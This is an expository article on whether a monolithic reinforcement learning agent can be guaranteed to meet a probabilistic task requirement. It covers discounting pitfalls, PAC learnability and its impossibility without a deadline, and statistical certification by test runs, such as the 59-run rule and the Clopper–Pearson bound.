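# Formal guarantees that a monolithic reinforcement learning agent meets a probabilistic task requirement

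## What would it mean to guarantee a learned agent's success rate?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Developers usually judge the agent by its average score on test runs. Where a failure could kill people or lose money, engineers also want a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that the agent will complete its task with at least some chosen probability. A monolithic agent does its whole task with a single decision rule trained end to end. Since 2021, some researchers have argued that such agents are especially hard to verify, and have proposed building systems from parts that are trained and checked separately.

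### A labyrinth with lava

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) began that line of research, and its example illustrates the basic ideas. A simulated robot starts in the top left corner of a labyrinth and must reach a goal in the bottom left corner with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms on the way contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt in failure.

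In the simpler version, the labyrinth is a grid. The robot's state is its position and orientation, and there are 1,600 possible states. The robot can turn left, turn right or move forward. The floor is slippery, so each action has a 10% chance of producing the result of a different one. The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

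The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose actions from what it observes. Here it is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. Training changes only the policy, not how slippery the floor is. A rollout is one complete run of the policy. The horizon is the number of steps within which the robot must finish, and it may be unlimited.

With these pieces the task requirement fits on one line:

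P(◇G | M, π, s₀) ≥ 1 − δ

M is the MDP, π the policy, s₀ the starting state, and G the set of target states (the goal square). The diamond means "eventually", so ◇G is the event that the rollout enters G at some point. With a horizon of T steps, this becomes ◇≤T G. δ is the highest failure rate the engineers will accept. In the labyrinth it is 0.05, which makes the right-hand side 0.95. The formula has no symbol for lava because a run that touches lava stops there and never reaches G. If runs in a task don't end at unsafe states, the requirement must specify those states too.

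The quantity on the left is the success probability, which depends on both the policy and the environment. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to survive five steps along a corridor and slips off with probability p at each step. The best policy always moves towards the goal and succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. If p is 1%, this is 0.951, which meets a requirement of 0.95, but if p is 2%, it is 0.904, so no policy can meet the requirement.

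The starting state matters as well. If a policy always succeeds from nineteen starting squares and always fails from the twentieth, its success rate averaged over the squares is 0.95, but its success rate from the twentieth is 0.

Training often produces a value function as well as a policy. The value function gives the expected total reward from following the policy from each state onward. The extended version of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the reward is 1 on first reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the value of the starting state equals the success probability.

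This holds only if a late reward counts as much as an early one, and in practice it rarely does. In the 2023 experiments, the training algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks the reward by 1% for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with a discount factor γ, a run that first reaches the target at step k counts for γᵏ instead of 1. Suppose a careful policy always reaches the goal after 100 steps, while a reckless one reaches it after 20 steps 60% of the time and otherwise fails. At γ = 0.99, the careful policy has a value of 0.37 and the reckless one 0.49. Reading these values as success probabilities would give the wrong probability for both policies and rank the reckless one above the careful one.

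### The probability and the confidence in it

Engineers who have only a simulator or a real robot must estimate the success probability from rollouts. The estimate can be wrong, so the guarantee also needs a confidence level. People easily mistake this second percentage for the success probability, especially because both are often 95%.

Suppose the robot crosses the labyrinth in 288 of 300 rollouts. The observed rate is 96%, above the required 95%, but a policy whose true rate is slightly below 95% could do as well by chance. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the usual exact method, gives a lower bound of about 93.6% at a confidence level of 95%, so the test has not established that the robot meets the requirement. The bound is much looser for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, reports that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of the two-sided 95%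 interval is only 83.2%. A robot with a true success rate of 83.2% would succeed in all 20 trials about one time in forty.

The confidence level describes how often the evaluation procedure gives a correct bound, not how often the robot succeeds. If many evaluators each ran their own 300 rollouts and computed a bound at 95% confidence, at least 95% of them would get a correct bound. More rollouts tighten the bound but don't change the robot's success rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program. The buyer sets a maximum failure probability, say 0.05, based on how much risk the application can bear, and a separate confidence level, say 90%, based on how much statistical error is tolerable. The policy passes only if the upper bound on its failure probability, computed at that confidence, is below the maximum.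 Neary and colleagues use δ for the failure probability they will accept, while GS and colleagues use it for the chance that the bound is wrong.

### Three things that go by the name of guarantee

Some guarantees apply to the training algorithm, so engineers can have them before any policy exists. Palasamudram and colleagues define two for the task of reaching a target. Under an asymptotic guarantee, the success probability of the current policy approaches that of the best possible policy as training continues indefinitely. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is more useful when training time is limited, because it ensures that after a finite number of samples the policy is close to the best one, with high confidence. Their setting assumes finitely many states and actions and a simulator that the algorithm can restart at will. Even then, a PAC guarantee is provably impossible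 without some further knowledge of the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability.

These guarantees compare the policy with the best one available, not with the required 0.95. In the corridor with a 2% slip probability, even a flawless training algorithm produces a policy that succeeds 90.4% of the time, which is too low for the engineers to use the robot.

A statistical bound, by contrast, applies to one finished policy, however it was trained. Schnitzer and colleagues derive bounds for any learned policy from rollouts alone, and the number of samples depends on the confidence the user wants, not on how many dimensions the state has. (They call their result "probably approximately correct", a label also used for guarantees about training.) This approach can handle an unlimited horizon even though the tester has to stop each run at some point. A run that has reached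 the goal remains a success, and counting unfinished runs as failures only makes the bound more cautious.

A statistical bound assumes that the rollouts are independent of one another and come from the same conditions as the robot's later use. Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator but doubtful on real hardware. *Physical AI* warns that hardware trials may be correlated through a shared set-up, the same operator or continuous operation.

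The remaining kind of guarantee is a mathematical proof about a finished policy in a modelled environment. The formula (1 − p)⁵ is a very simple proof of this kind, since it gives the answer without running the agent. A proof is also possible for the grid labyrinth. The policy fixes the action probabilities in each of the 1,600 states, and the MDP fixes the probabilities of what follows each action, so the success probabilities satisfy one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve them all. The answer has no confidence level because it isn't estimated from sample runs. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) makes calculations of this type on a small grid world with random moves and confirms the success probabilities with PRISM, a program that computes them from a finite model.

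When a robot's position and speed are continuous, there is no finite list of equations to solve. A guarantee then requires either enclosing all the states the robot could reach or finding a certificate, which is a function of the state whose checkable properties prove a lower bound on the success probability.

A proof of an agent's success rate applies to a model of the environment. Most methods assume that the engineers know the environment's dynamics or can approximate them accurately, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the proof is still correct for the model, but the real robot may end up in the lava more often than the proof allows. Many methods also put conditions on the network. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods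 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that current tools often handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks of a particular mathematical form.

Much of the mature software for checking networks proves properties of single decisions, for instance that the policy never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound. They also write that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures, which is a good reason to insist on a proof when a failure must never happen. However, a required success rate of 0.95 permits one failure in twenty, and testing can show whether a robot fails more often than that, up to the test's confidence level.

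### What Neary and colleagues claim

Neary and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2021 paper that verifying reinforcement learning systems is "difficult", and that this is "particularly true" of monolithic end-to-end approaches. The 2023 version repeats the claim word for word. Their reason is that many model-free algorithms (ones that learn without building a model of the environment) "only output the learned policy and its estimated value function", which makes them "opaque for verification purposes". Large observation and action spaces and complicated reward functions make verification harder still. Neary and colleagues propose training a separate component for each room and combining the components' success probabilities in a small model of the whole.

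That is the full extent of it. Neither paper contains a theorem about monolithic agents, and the passage is there to motivate the remedy.

The reason they give is valid but limited. A trained network is a long list of numbers that doesn't show where the network works and where it doesn't. The value function could have helped, but the training algorithm supplies only another network's estimate of the discounted value. In the continuous version of the labyrinth, where the robot is a rolling ball, the reward also included penalties for distance from the exit and for touching lava, so the value there is not a probability at all.

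Still, "opaque" needs some qualification, because a value function can in principle provide a proof. Abate and colleagues prove that if a policy succeeds with probability 1, subtracting the exact value function from a constant yields a valid certificate, given a suitable reward and some further conditions. The theorem does not cover success with probability 0.95, and it requires the exact value function, not an estimate.

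The charge of opacity applies equally to the components. In the grid labyrinth, each component is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Neary and colleagues used the same architecture and training algorithm for the monolithic agent they compared it with. They checked each component by running it 300 times, which they concede gives "only rough estimates" of the lower bound they need. One could test a monolithic agent the same way, by running it 300 times from the starting square.

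Neary and colleagues' experiments compare how many training steps the monolithic agent and the decomposed system need, and don't test whether a monolithic agent is verifiable. In the grid labyrinth, the monolithic agent took roughly 30 million steps to learn the task, while the decomposed system took fewer than 2 million. In the continuous labyrinth, the monolithic agent had not learned the task after 13 million steps, while the decomposed system needed 450,000. Neary and colleagues say the comparison is not fair, because the decomposed system receives the entry and exit points of every room in advance.

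Failing to learn a task is a different problem from learning it well but being unable to prove it. In the first case, the agent has no success rate worth guaranteeing. A disappointing training run is also weak evidence about what is possible. In one experiment, the component for the upper lava room stalled at an estimated success rate of 0.88, which Neary and colleagues attributed to the slippery floor, yet it reached 0.94 in another experiment where the network saw only camera images.

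None of this shows that it is impossible to guarantee that a monolithic agent meets a probabilistic requirement, though some later authors come closer to saying so. Abate and colleagues write that existing methods for learning logically specified tasks lack formal guarantees that a trained policy succeeds "with any given probability", except possibly when the states and actions are finite, but their statement covers only existing methods. Manganaris and colleagues offer a hedged judgement that confidence in robot policies "appears to be fundamentally constrained" by the complexity that makes those policies useful.

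These papers therefore leave open whether "cannot" is true, and the answer may differ for training algorithms, tests and proofs. The broadest version of the claim is false in the grid labyrinth, where the 1,600 equations give the exact success probability of any policy that chooses its actions from the current state, monolithic or not. The serious cases are those with continuous states, a large network, or no trustworthy model of the environment. Even in these cases, an obstacle counts against monolithic agents in particular only if splitting the task into parts removes or reduces it.

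## Can a training algorithm promise a good enough policy?

Training looks for the policy with the highest value, and discounting can give a policy that fails the task requirement a higher value than one that meets it. Suppose policy A reaches the goal in 90% of runs and takes 10 steps, while policy B reaches it in 99% of runs but takes 60 steps. The reward is again 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. Policy A has a value of 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.814, and policy B has a value of 0.99 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.542. A flawless training algorithm therefore returns A, even if the task requires reaching the goal with probability at least 0.95, which only B does. More training won't help, because A is the better policy by the measure the engineers chose.

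Raising the discount factor helps here, because B has the higher value above roughly 0.9981. But that threshold depends on how long B takes. If B needed 600 steps, its value would be 0.543 even at a discount factor of 0.999, compared with 0.891 for A. Engineers who don't yet know the environment can't tell how close to 1 the factor has to be.

### Turning a requirement into rewards

A cleverer reward can't always avoid the problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a translation as a procedure that takes the states, the actions and the requirement, and produces rewards and a discount factor. The procedure doesn't get the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the rewards also maximises the success probability, whatever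 the transition probabilities are. Alur and colleagues proved that with discounted rewards, no translation preserves optimality for "eventually reach the target" or for "never enter an unsafe state".

The proof uses an environment with four states. From the start state, a direct action leads to the target, and another action leads to a waiting state. If the direct action always works and an agent in the waiting state stays there forever, the rewards must rank the direct action higher by some margin. The proof then changes the probabilities slightly, so that the direct action occasionally ends in a dead end and an agent in the waiting state has a tiny chance per step of moving on to the target. Waiting is now the better choice, because it reaches the target with probability 1. But the agent waits so long that discounting reduces later rewards to almost nothing, so the rewards still rank the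 direct action higher. The argument works even for rewards that depend on the agent's whole history.

The theorem is about exact optimality, and the direct action in its proof may fail only rarely, so the theorem alone doesn't show that much is lost. The example of A and B shows that the loss can be large enough to matter with the usual reward.

Discounting causes this problem, and Alur and colleagues show that using the average reward instead avoids it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step after it has reached the target and 0 for every step before, and its objective is the average reward per step over an infinite run. A run that reaches the target averages 1, however late it arrives, and any other run averages 0. The expected average therefore equals the success probability, which is 0.90 for A and 0.99 for B.

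This is not enough for requirements that depend on earlier events. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then idles forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that only ever idles. They proved that long-run average rewards can express every requirement in a large family of logical formulas, provided the rewards come from a "reward machine", a small automaton that records past events (here, the number of visits). This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

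A correct reward exists for a plain "reach the target" requirement, so the remaining difficulty is in the learning. Discounted reward has a property that Alur and colleagues call robustness. If the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities are slightly off, the policy that is best for the estimates is still nearly best in the real environment. Success over an unlimited horizon lacks this property. An agent that stays safe by standing still is safe forever if it never slips, but if it slips with probability one in a hundred million at each step, it is certain to fall eventually. Alur and colleagues describe an environment in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities turns the best policy into one that succeeds with probability 0. A learner with finitely many samples always has small errors in its estimates, so this lack of robustness is a serious problem for any guarantee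 about what it will learn.

### A room with two levers

A PAC guarantee is a promise of this kind, and its exact form matters. Let V(π) be the success probability of the policy that training produces, and V* the highest success probability any policy can have. The algorithm draws N sample transitions and must satisfy

P( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − α

for every tolerance ε and every error rate α the user may choose. The outer probability is over the luck of the training samples. (The literature usually writes δ for α, but δ already stands here for the failure rate that engineers accept in the finished agent.) N may grow with the number of states and actions, with 1/ε and with 1/α, but only as a polynomial. It may not depend on the transition probabilities. To use such a guarantee for a 0.95 requirement, one needs ε to be no larger than V* − 0.95, and V* is unknown before training.

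Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee for a task without a time limit. For example, a robot stands in front of two levers, and pulling either one nearly always does nothing. With a small probability p, one lever opens a door to the goal and the other drops the robot into a trap it can't leave. The good lever is on the left in one version of the world and on the right in the other. In both versions, the policy of pulling the good lever until the door opens succeeds with probability 1.

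Until something happens, the two versions produce identical data. The chance that the learner has seen anything happen after N pulls is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 1,000,000 and p = 10⁻⁸, this is about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, the learner has a million records of levers that did nothing, so it has to guess.

The learner also can't choose a policy that succeeds at least 95% of the time in both versions, because any policy's success probabilities in the two versions add up to exactly 1. The robot eventually leaves the room, and the lever it pulled last leads to the goal in one version and to the trap in the other. A policy that succeeds at least 95% of the time in one version therefore succeeds at most 5% of the time in the other. After a million pulls, any learner has at least a 49.5% chance of producing a bad policy in at least one of the two versions.

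From this, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples:

N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − p)

For an error rate α of 5% and p = 10⁻⁸, the learner needs at least 230 million samples. With p = 10⁻¹² it needs at least 2.3 trillion, even though the room still has three states and two actions. Any number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy is too small for some value of p.

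The impossibility also holds for a fixed threshold such as 0.95, because the best policy succeeds with probability 1 in both versions. No algorithm can guarantee that, after a number of samples fixed in advance, it will return a policy that meets the 0.95 requirement whenever one exists.

Yang and colleagues' result also holds when the learner can start from any state and try any action there, which a real robot can't do, and when the resulting policy can depend on everything the robot has seen.

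They also ran existing algorithms on a version of this environment and on a small grid world, using fifteen combinations of reward scheme and learning method. In the lever environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each p, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how many samples are needed.

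### What a deadline changes

The full theorem covers every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for requirements on how a run unfolds, with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL requirement is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps H is always enough to decide whether a run has met it. For example, "reach the goal within 500 steps" is finitary, but "reach the goal eventually" isn't.

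They extend the lever argument to every other formula by showing that an infinite-horizon requirement always allows a certain kind of loop. A run can go round this loop any number of times, with one verdict if it stays there forever and the opposite verdict if it leaves along a certain path. The loop replaces the room with the levers. With suitable state labels, the formula is true exactly when the run reaches the goal, so the lower bound on N carries over.

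Alur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety requirements ("never enter an unsafe state"), and they note that a modified proof covers reaching a target. Their proof compares an environment in which nothing ever goes wrong with two variants that each have a very rare slip in a different place. With high probability, the learner sees the same data in all three, yet no policy is close to optimal in both variants. Their theorem needs only one safety requirement that no PAC algorithm can learn, whereas Yang and colleagues show that no PAC algorithm can learn any non-finitary formula, so the Yang result gives the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas.

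With a deadline, an event that matters for the task can't be too rare to find in training, because the number of samples may grow with H. This is true even though the levers are as rare as before. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps and p = 10⁻⁸. Even the best policy then reaches the goal with a probability of only about 0.00001, so every policy is within about 0.00001 of the best. The PAC guarantee therefore holds for any practical tolerance, but it's useless to an engineer who needs a success probability of 0.95. Making 0.95 achievable requires a deadline of about 300 million steps, and the learner then has a 95% chance of seeing what a lever does in a single full-length rollout.

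How many samples does that take? Yang and colleagues get the positive half of the theorem from an existing algorithm for finite horizons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs at most about

|S|·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·|A|·H⁴/ε

transitions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For an environment the size of the grid labyrinth, with 1,600 states and three actions, a deadline of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 77 quadrillion. The true figure in the formula is higher still, because the algorithm also has to keep track of progress through the requirement. Neary and colleagues' monolithic agent learned the labyrinth in about 30 million steps, without any such guarantee. The bound is a worst case over all environments of that size, so it doesn't predict what a particular one needs. It does mean that a task can be on the right side of the theorem and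 still be far too expensive to learn with a proved guarantee.

Writing a time limit into the requirement avoids the impossibility theorem. This is possible for most robots, because they run on batteries, and for most tasks, because success is worthless after some point. The theorem still applies to open-ended requirements, such as that a controller never let a reactor overheat, and to requirements for which nobody can say what time limit would be long enough.

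### What a learner has to know in advance

The other option is to give the learner some information about the environment, most commonly the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min. Suppose the engineers know that every possible transition in the lever room has a probability of at least 0.001. After 2,995 pulls without effect, the learner can conclude that the lever does nothing, because a working lever would go that long without effect less than 5% of the time. Palasamudram and colleagues use a rule of this form to decide when a simulated run is stuck in a loop with no exit.

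A learner can also work with a time scale instead of a probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly the time after which a finite run shows, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run would keep repeating. The algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in this time and the usual quantities. In the lever room the recurrence time grows as p shrinks, so the sampling burden Yang and colleagues identified remains, but the user now states it at the outset.

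Another option is the expected distance to the target, counted over successful runs only. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) shows how this turns an open-ended task into one with a deadline. If L bounds the expected distance under some best policy, then cutting every run off at

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps changes the success probability by at most ε/2. The reason is that if successful runs take L steps on average, only a small fraction of them can take many times longer. The learner then solves the finite-horizon task with a tolerance of ε/2 and stays within ε overall. For policy B, with L = 60, and a tolerance of 0.01, the cut-off is 12,200 steps. The result covers games between two players, of which an ordinary MDP is the special case with only one player making choices.

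These assumptions all limit how long an important event can stay hidden. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states the general principle in its title. "Continuous" means that a long enough opening stretch of a run determines the run's score to within any chosen tolerance, and "computably" means that an algorithm can work out how long the stretch must be. Discounted reward and success by a deadline both meet this condition, but success at an unspecified time doesn't, because a run that hasn't succeeded after a billion steps may still succeed on the next.

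Engineers who wrote the simulator can read p_min off the code. In the grid labyrinth, for example, they chose how slippery the floor is. Outside a simulator, p_min is much harder to find, and the learner can't check it from its own data, because that would mean solving the lever problem. If the engineers enter 0.001 and the true value is 10⁻⁸, the learner classifies the good lever as dead after 2,995 silent pulls, and its guarantee fails without warning.

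A weaker guarantee, which Yang and colleagues call best-effort, requires no such prior knowledge. The algorithm runs for as long as the user allows, then reports a policy and the ε it has established. In the worst case ε is 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy, but the user can see this from the reported value.

### Guarantees without a date

Since 2024, several results have weakened the PAC guarantee in a different way, by dropping the fixed number of samples. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm converges to the best success probability for all LTL requirements without prior information about the environment. Le and colleagues proved that one does. Their algorithm converts the requirement into long-run average rewards, using the reward machines described above, and then solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors closer and closer to 1. This deals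 with the problem of A and B because the discount factors eventually pass whatever value is needed for B to come out ahead.

Palasamudram and colleagues obtain a stronger result for the task of reaching a target by guessing p_min. Their algorithm works in stages. At stage k it assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets its tolerance and permitted error rate to the same value. If the guess is too high, the policy from that stage has no guarantee. But the guess halves at each stage, so it eventually drops below the true p_min, and from then on every stage has a valid PAC guarantee.

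The tolerance also halves at each stage. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between their best and next-best success probabilities. Once the tolerance is smaller than that gap, any such policy within the tolerance of the best must be optimal. The error rates ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong, and from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

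That stage depends on p_min and the gap, and the user knows neither. If the algorithm has produced the same policy at the last five stages, it may have reached that stage, or it may be in the lever room with a guess that's still far too high. The proof doesn't give a usable schedule. It has to allow for the least likely transition lying at the end of a long chain of unlikely ones, so for an environment with 1,600 states and three actions, its formula requires more than 10¹²⁰⁰ simulations in the first stage alone.

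The implementation uses practical shortcuts and does far better than that. Palasamudram and colleagues tested it on nine standard benchmark models, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours per trial. In the median case, the policy's success probability settled at stage 2. On one benchmark, a model of philosophers who compete for shared forks, they also tracked the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best achievable success probability. These bounds began to move closer together only at around stage 16. The algorithm found a good policy long before it had evidence that the policy was good. The researchers could recognise the policy early because they knew the right answer for each benchmark, which an engineer with a new task does not know.

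Regret offers a way to say something at a finite time. In Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, the learner tries one policy per episode, and its regret after K episodes is the total shortfall

R(K) = Σ (V* − V(πₖ)), summed over k = 1, …, K

An algorithm is "regret-free" if the average shortfall R(K)/K goes to zero. In each episode, the algorithm estimates a range of plausible transition probabilities from its counts, computes the best policy for the most favourable of them, and follows it until the robot reaches the goal or a deadline passes. The deadlines get longer as training goes on. If the favourable assumption was wrong, the episode supplies data to correct it. Majumdar and colleagues proved that, at a confidence level the user chooses, the regret grows roughly as √K, so the average falls roughly as 1/√K.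 The user can stop when the bound on the average is small enough.

This tells the user how long to train, but the user must supply p_min as an input. The guarantee also covers the average over policies, not the last one. An average regret of 0.01 after 10,000 episodes is compatible with 100 policies that always fail where the best always succeeds, and the final policy may be one of them. Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may keep producing suboptimal policies forever, as long as they become rare. An engineer who only cares about the overall success rate can solve this by keeping all 10,000 policies and drawing one at random for each run, though few people would want to operate a robot that way. If the best policy succeeds 97% of the time, the random mixture succeeds 96% of the time.

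The proved bound is again very loose. For an environment with 1,600 states and three actions, its leading term alone requires about 39 trillion episodes to guarantee an average regret below 0.01, even with the deadline and logarithmic factors set to 1. In a small grid world, Majumdar and colleagues found that their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues, so it performs better in practice than the bound suggests.

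### How far the theorems reach

None of these impossibility results is specific to monolithic agents. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers any procedure that samples transitions and returns a policy, and the policy may use the whole history of the run. A set of components with a rule for switching between them is such a policy. If one room of the labyrinth contains the two levers, the component for that room faces the same problem as the monolithic agent. Neary and colleagues' decomposed system is given each room's entry and exit points in advance, but these don't reveal which lever opens the door. Their components also have time limits, which make each subtask learnable, and a time limit on the whole task makes it learnable for a monolithic agent too.

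The theorems also don't rule out testing a policy after training. A procedure can train a policy, test it on fresh rollouts, and release it only if it passes. With a properly designed test, the procedure can guarantee that it will rarely release a policy below 0.95. In the lever room, it would usually release nothing. It can't guarantee that it will release a good policy by a given date in every environment where one exists.

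The negative results still apply to the networks that people actually train. An algorithm that can't handle every three-state environment can't handle every environment in a broader class that includes them, and replacing a table with a deep network doesn't change the data the learner sees. The positive results, however, depend on finitely many states, and most of the algorithms behind them count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot with a continuous position and speed hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so those counts don't build up, and a smallest nonzero transition probability usually doesn't exist. Palasamudram and colleagues name methods that learn a policy without building a model as the next step for their approach, so their guarantee doesn't yet cover the most common kind of deep reinforcement learning.

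Alur and colleagues observe that algorithms for logical requirements often work well anyway, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments "may have additional structure that makes learning possible". That's plausible, since few real tasks depend on a fact that the agent can learn only from an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. But a guarantee can rely on that structure only after someone has stated it as an assumption and shown that the environment satisfies it. Even in the grid labyrinth, where there are finitely many states and the engineers know every probability, the positive theorems cover only particular algorithms, not the one that trained Neary and colleagues' networks.

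## Can a trained agent be certified by testing?

A tester can evaluate a trained network without examining its internals by running the policy on the robot repeatedly and recording whether each run succeeds. With enough successful runs, even a monolithic agent can have a statistical guarantee.

### Fifty-nine runs

Suppose a policy misses the task requirement, so its true success probability is below 1 − δ. The chance that it still succeeds in n independent runs in a row is less than (1 − δ)ⁿ. A tester who releases only policies with n straight successes, and who wants to pass a bad policy with probability at most α, therefore needs (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives

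n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − δ)

With δ and α both 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 runs are enough. The table gives the number of runs for stricter requirements at the same 95% confidence level. The last column assumes a single robot that operates continuously and takes one minute per run.

| Required success probability | Runs without a failure | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 1 hour |
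| 0.99 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 0.999999 | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

For small δ, n is roughly 3/δ, so each additional nine in the requirement multiplies the number of runs by ten. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% has a much smaller effect, increasing the 59 runs to 90.

The test needs only 59 runs, but it rejects many good policies, so failing it is weak evidence that a policy is bad. A policy with a true success probability of 0.98 completes 59 runs without a failure only 30% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a success probability of about 0.999.

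### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the rule to tests with failures. After k failures in n runs, the tester looks for the failure probability u at which a result this good or better would have a chance of exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i = 0, …, k

At the chosen confidence, the true failure probability is at most u. If k is 0, the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = α, which is the rule for tests without failures.

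GS and colleagues tabulate how many runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy's failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. The last policy's observed failure rate is 4.4%, so close to the limit that it takes a lot of data to distinguish it from a policy that just misses.

A longer test is less likely to reject a good policy. A tester who plans 300 runs can allow eight failures at 95% confidence. The policy with a success probability of 0.98 then passes 85% of the time instead of 30%.

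Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound. If p̂ is the observed success rate, then at confidence 1 − α the true rate is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

For 288 successes in 300 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 88.9%, against 93.6% from Clopper–Pearson. Establishing 95% with no failures takes 600 runs, ten times as many as with Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's inequality also covers quantities other than success and failure, such as total reward, as long as they have known limits, but the bound gets looser as those limits get wider. In one of GS and colleagues' experiments, a policy had a mean reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs, and the lower bound on its expected reward was −273.54. The gap of 300 corresponds to an assumed reward range of about 20,000. For a task requirement, counting successes is much more informative.

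The textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution isn't safe here because, after 59 successes in 59 runs, it has zero width and puts the success probability at exactly 1. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval as the default for yes-or-no outcomes because its confidence level is correct for every sample size.

Computer scientists call this kind of testing statistical model checking when the runs come from a formal model and a program checks each run against a precise requirement. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version by Gros and colleagues for learned policies. The checker simulates the MDP and runs the network to get an action at every step, but doesn't use the network's internals. The method requires an executable model of the task, which a test on a real robot does not.

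Running the policy is also a better test than measuring how often it agrees with an expert. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of an icy grid with holes, where a network chooses the expert's action in every state except one, and there it moves into a hole. The network agrees with the expert almost perfectly, but if most routes go through that state, most runs fail.

### Stopping early

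Testers like to look at the results as they come in, which a fixed-size test doesn't allow. Suppose a policy fails once in its 59 runs. The tester knows that one failure in 93 runs would also be acceptable, so does 34 more. If the true success probability is exactly 0.95, the option to continue raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. Also accepting two failures in 124 runs raises it to 9.3%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn robotics researchers that adding trials in this way is a form of p-hacking, because it gives a positive result more opportunities to occur by chance.

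GS and colleagues suggest increasing the number of runs only while a pass still looks feasible, but they give no correction for doing so. Giving up early on a hopeless policy can't cause a false pass, but recomputing an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after each batch and stopping at the first pass makes one more likely.

A sequential test lets the tester stop at any time. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the tool in *SOCRATES* (2020) uses to verify neural networks. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the policy's success probability is at most 0.95 and that it is at least 0.97. A simple one-sided version starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. The policy passes when the score reaches 20. If the policy's success probability is at most 0.95, the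 score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however long the test goes on.

A policy passes after 144 runs if it never fails, and each failure adds about 25 runs. A policy with a success probability of 0.99 needs about 190 runs on average, and one at 0.97 needs about 610. The full test also has a lower limit at which the tester rejects the policy. Success probabilities between 0.95 and 0.97 form the indifference region, where a policy is good enough but the test may well fail to pass it.

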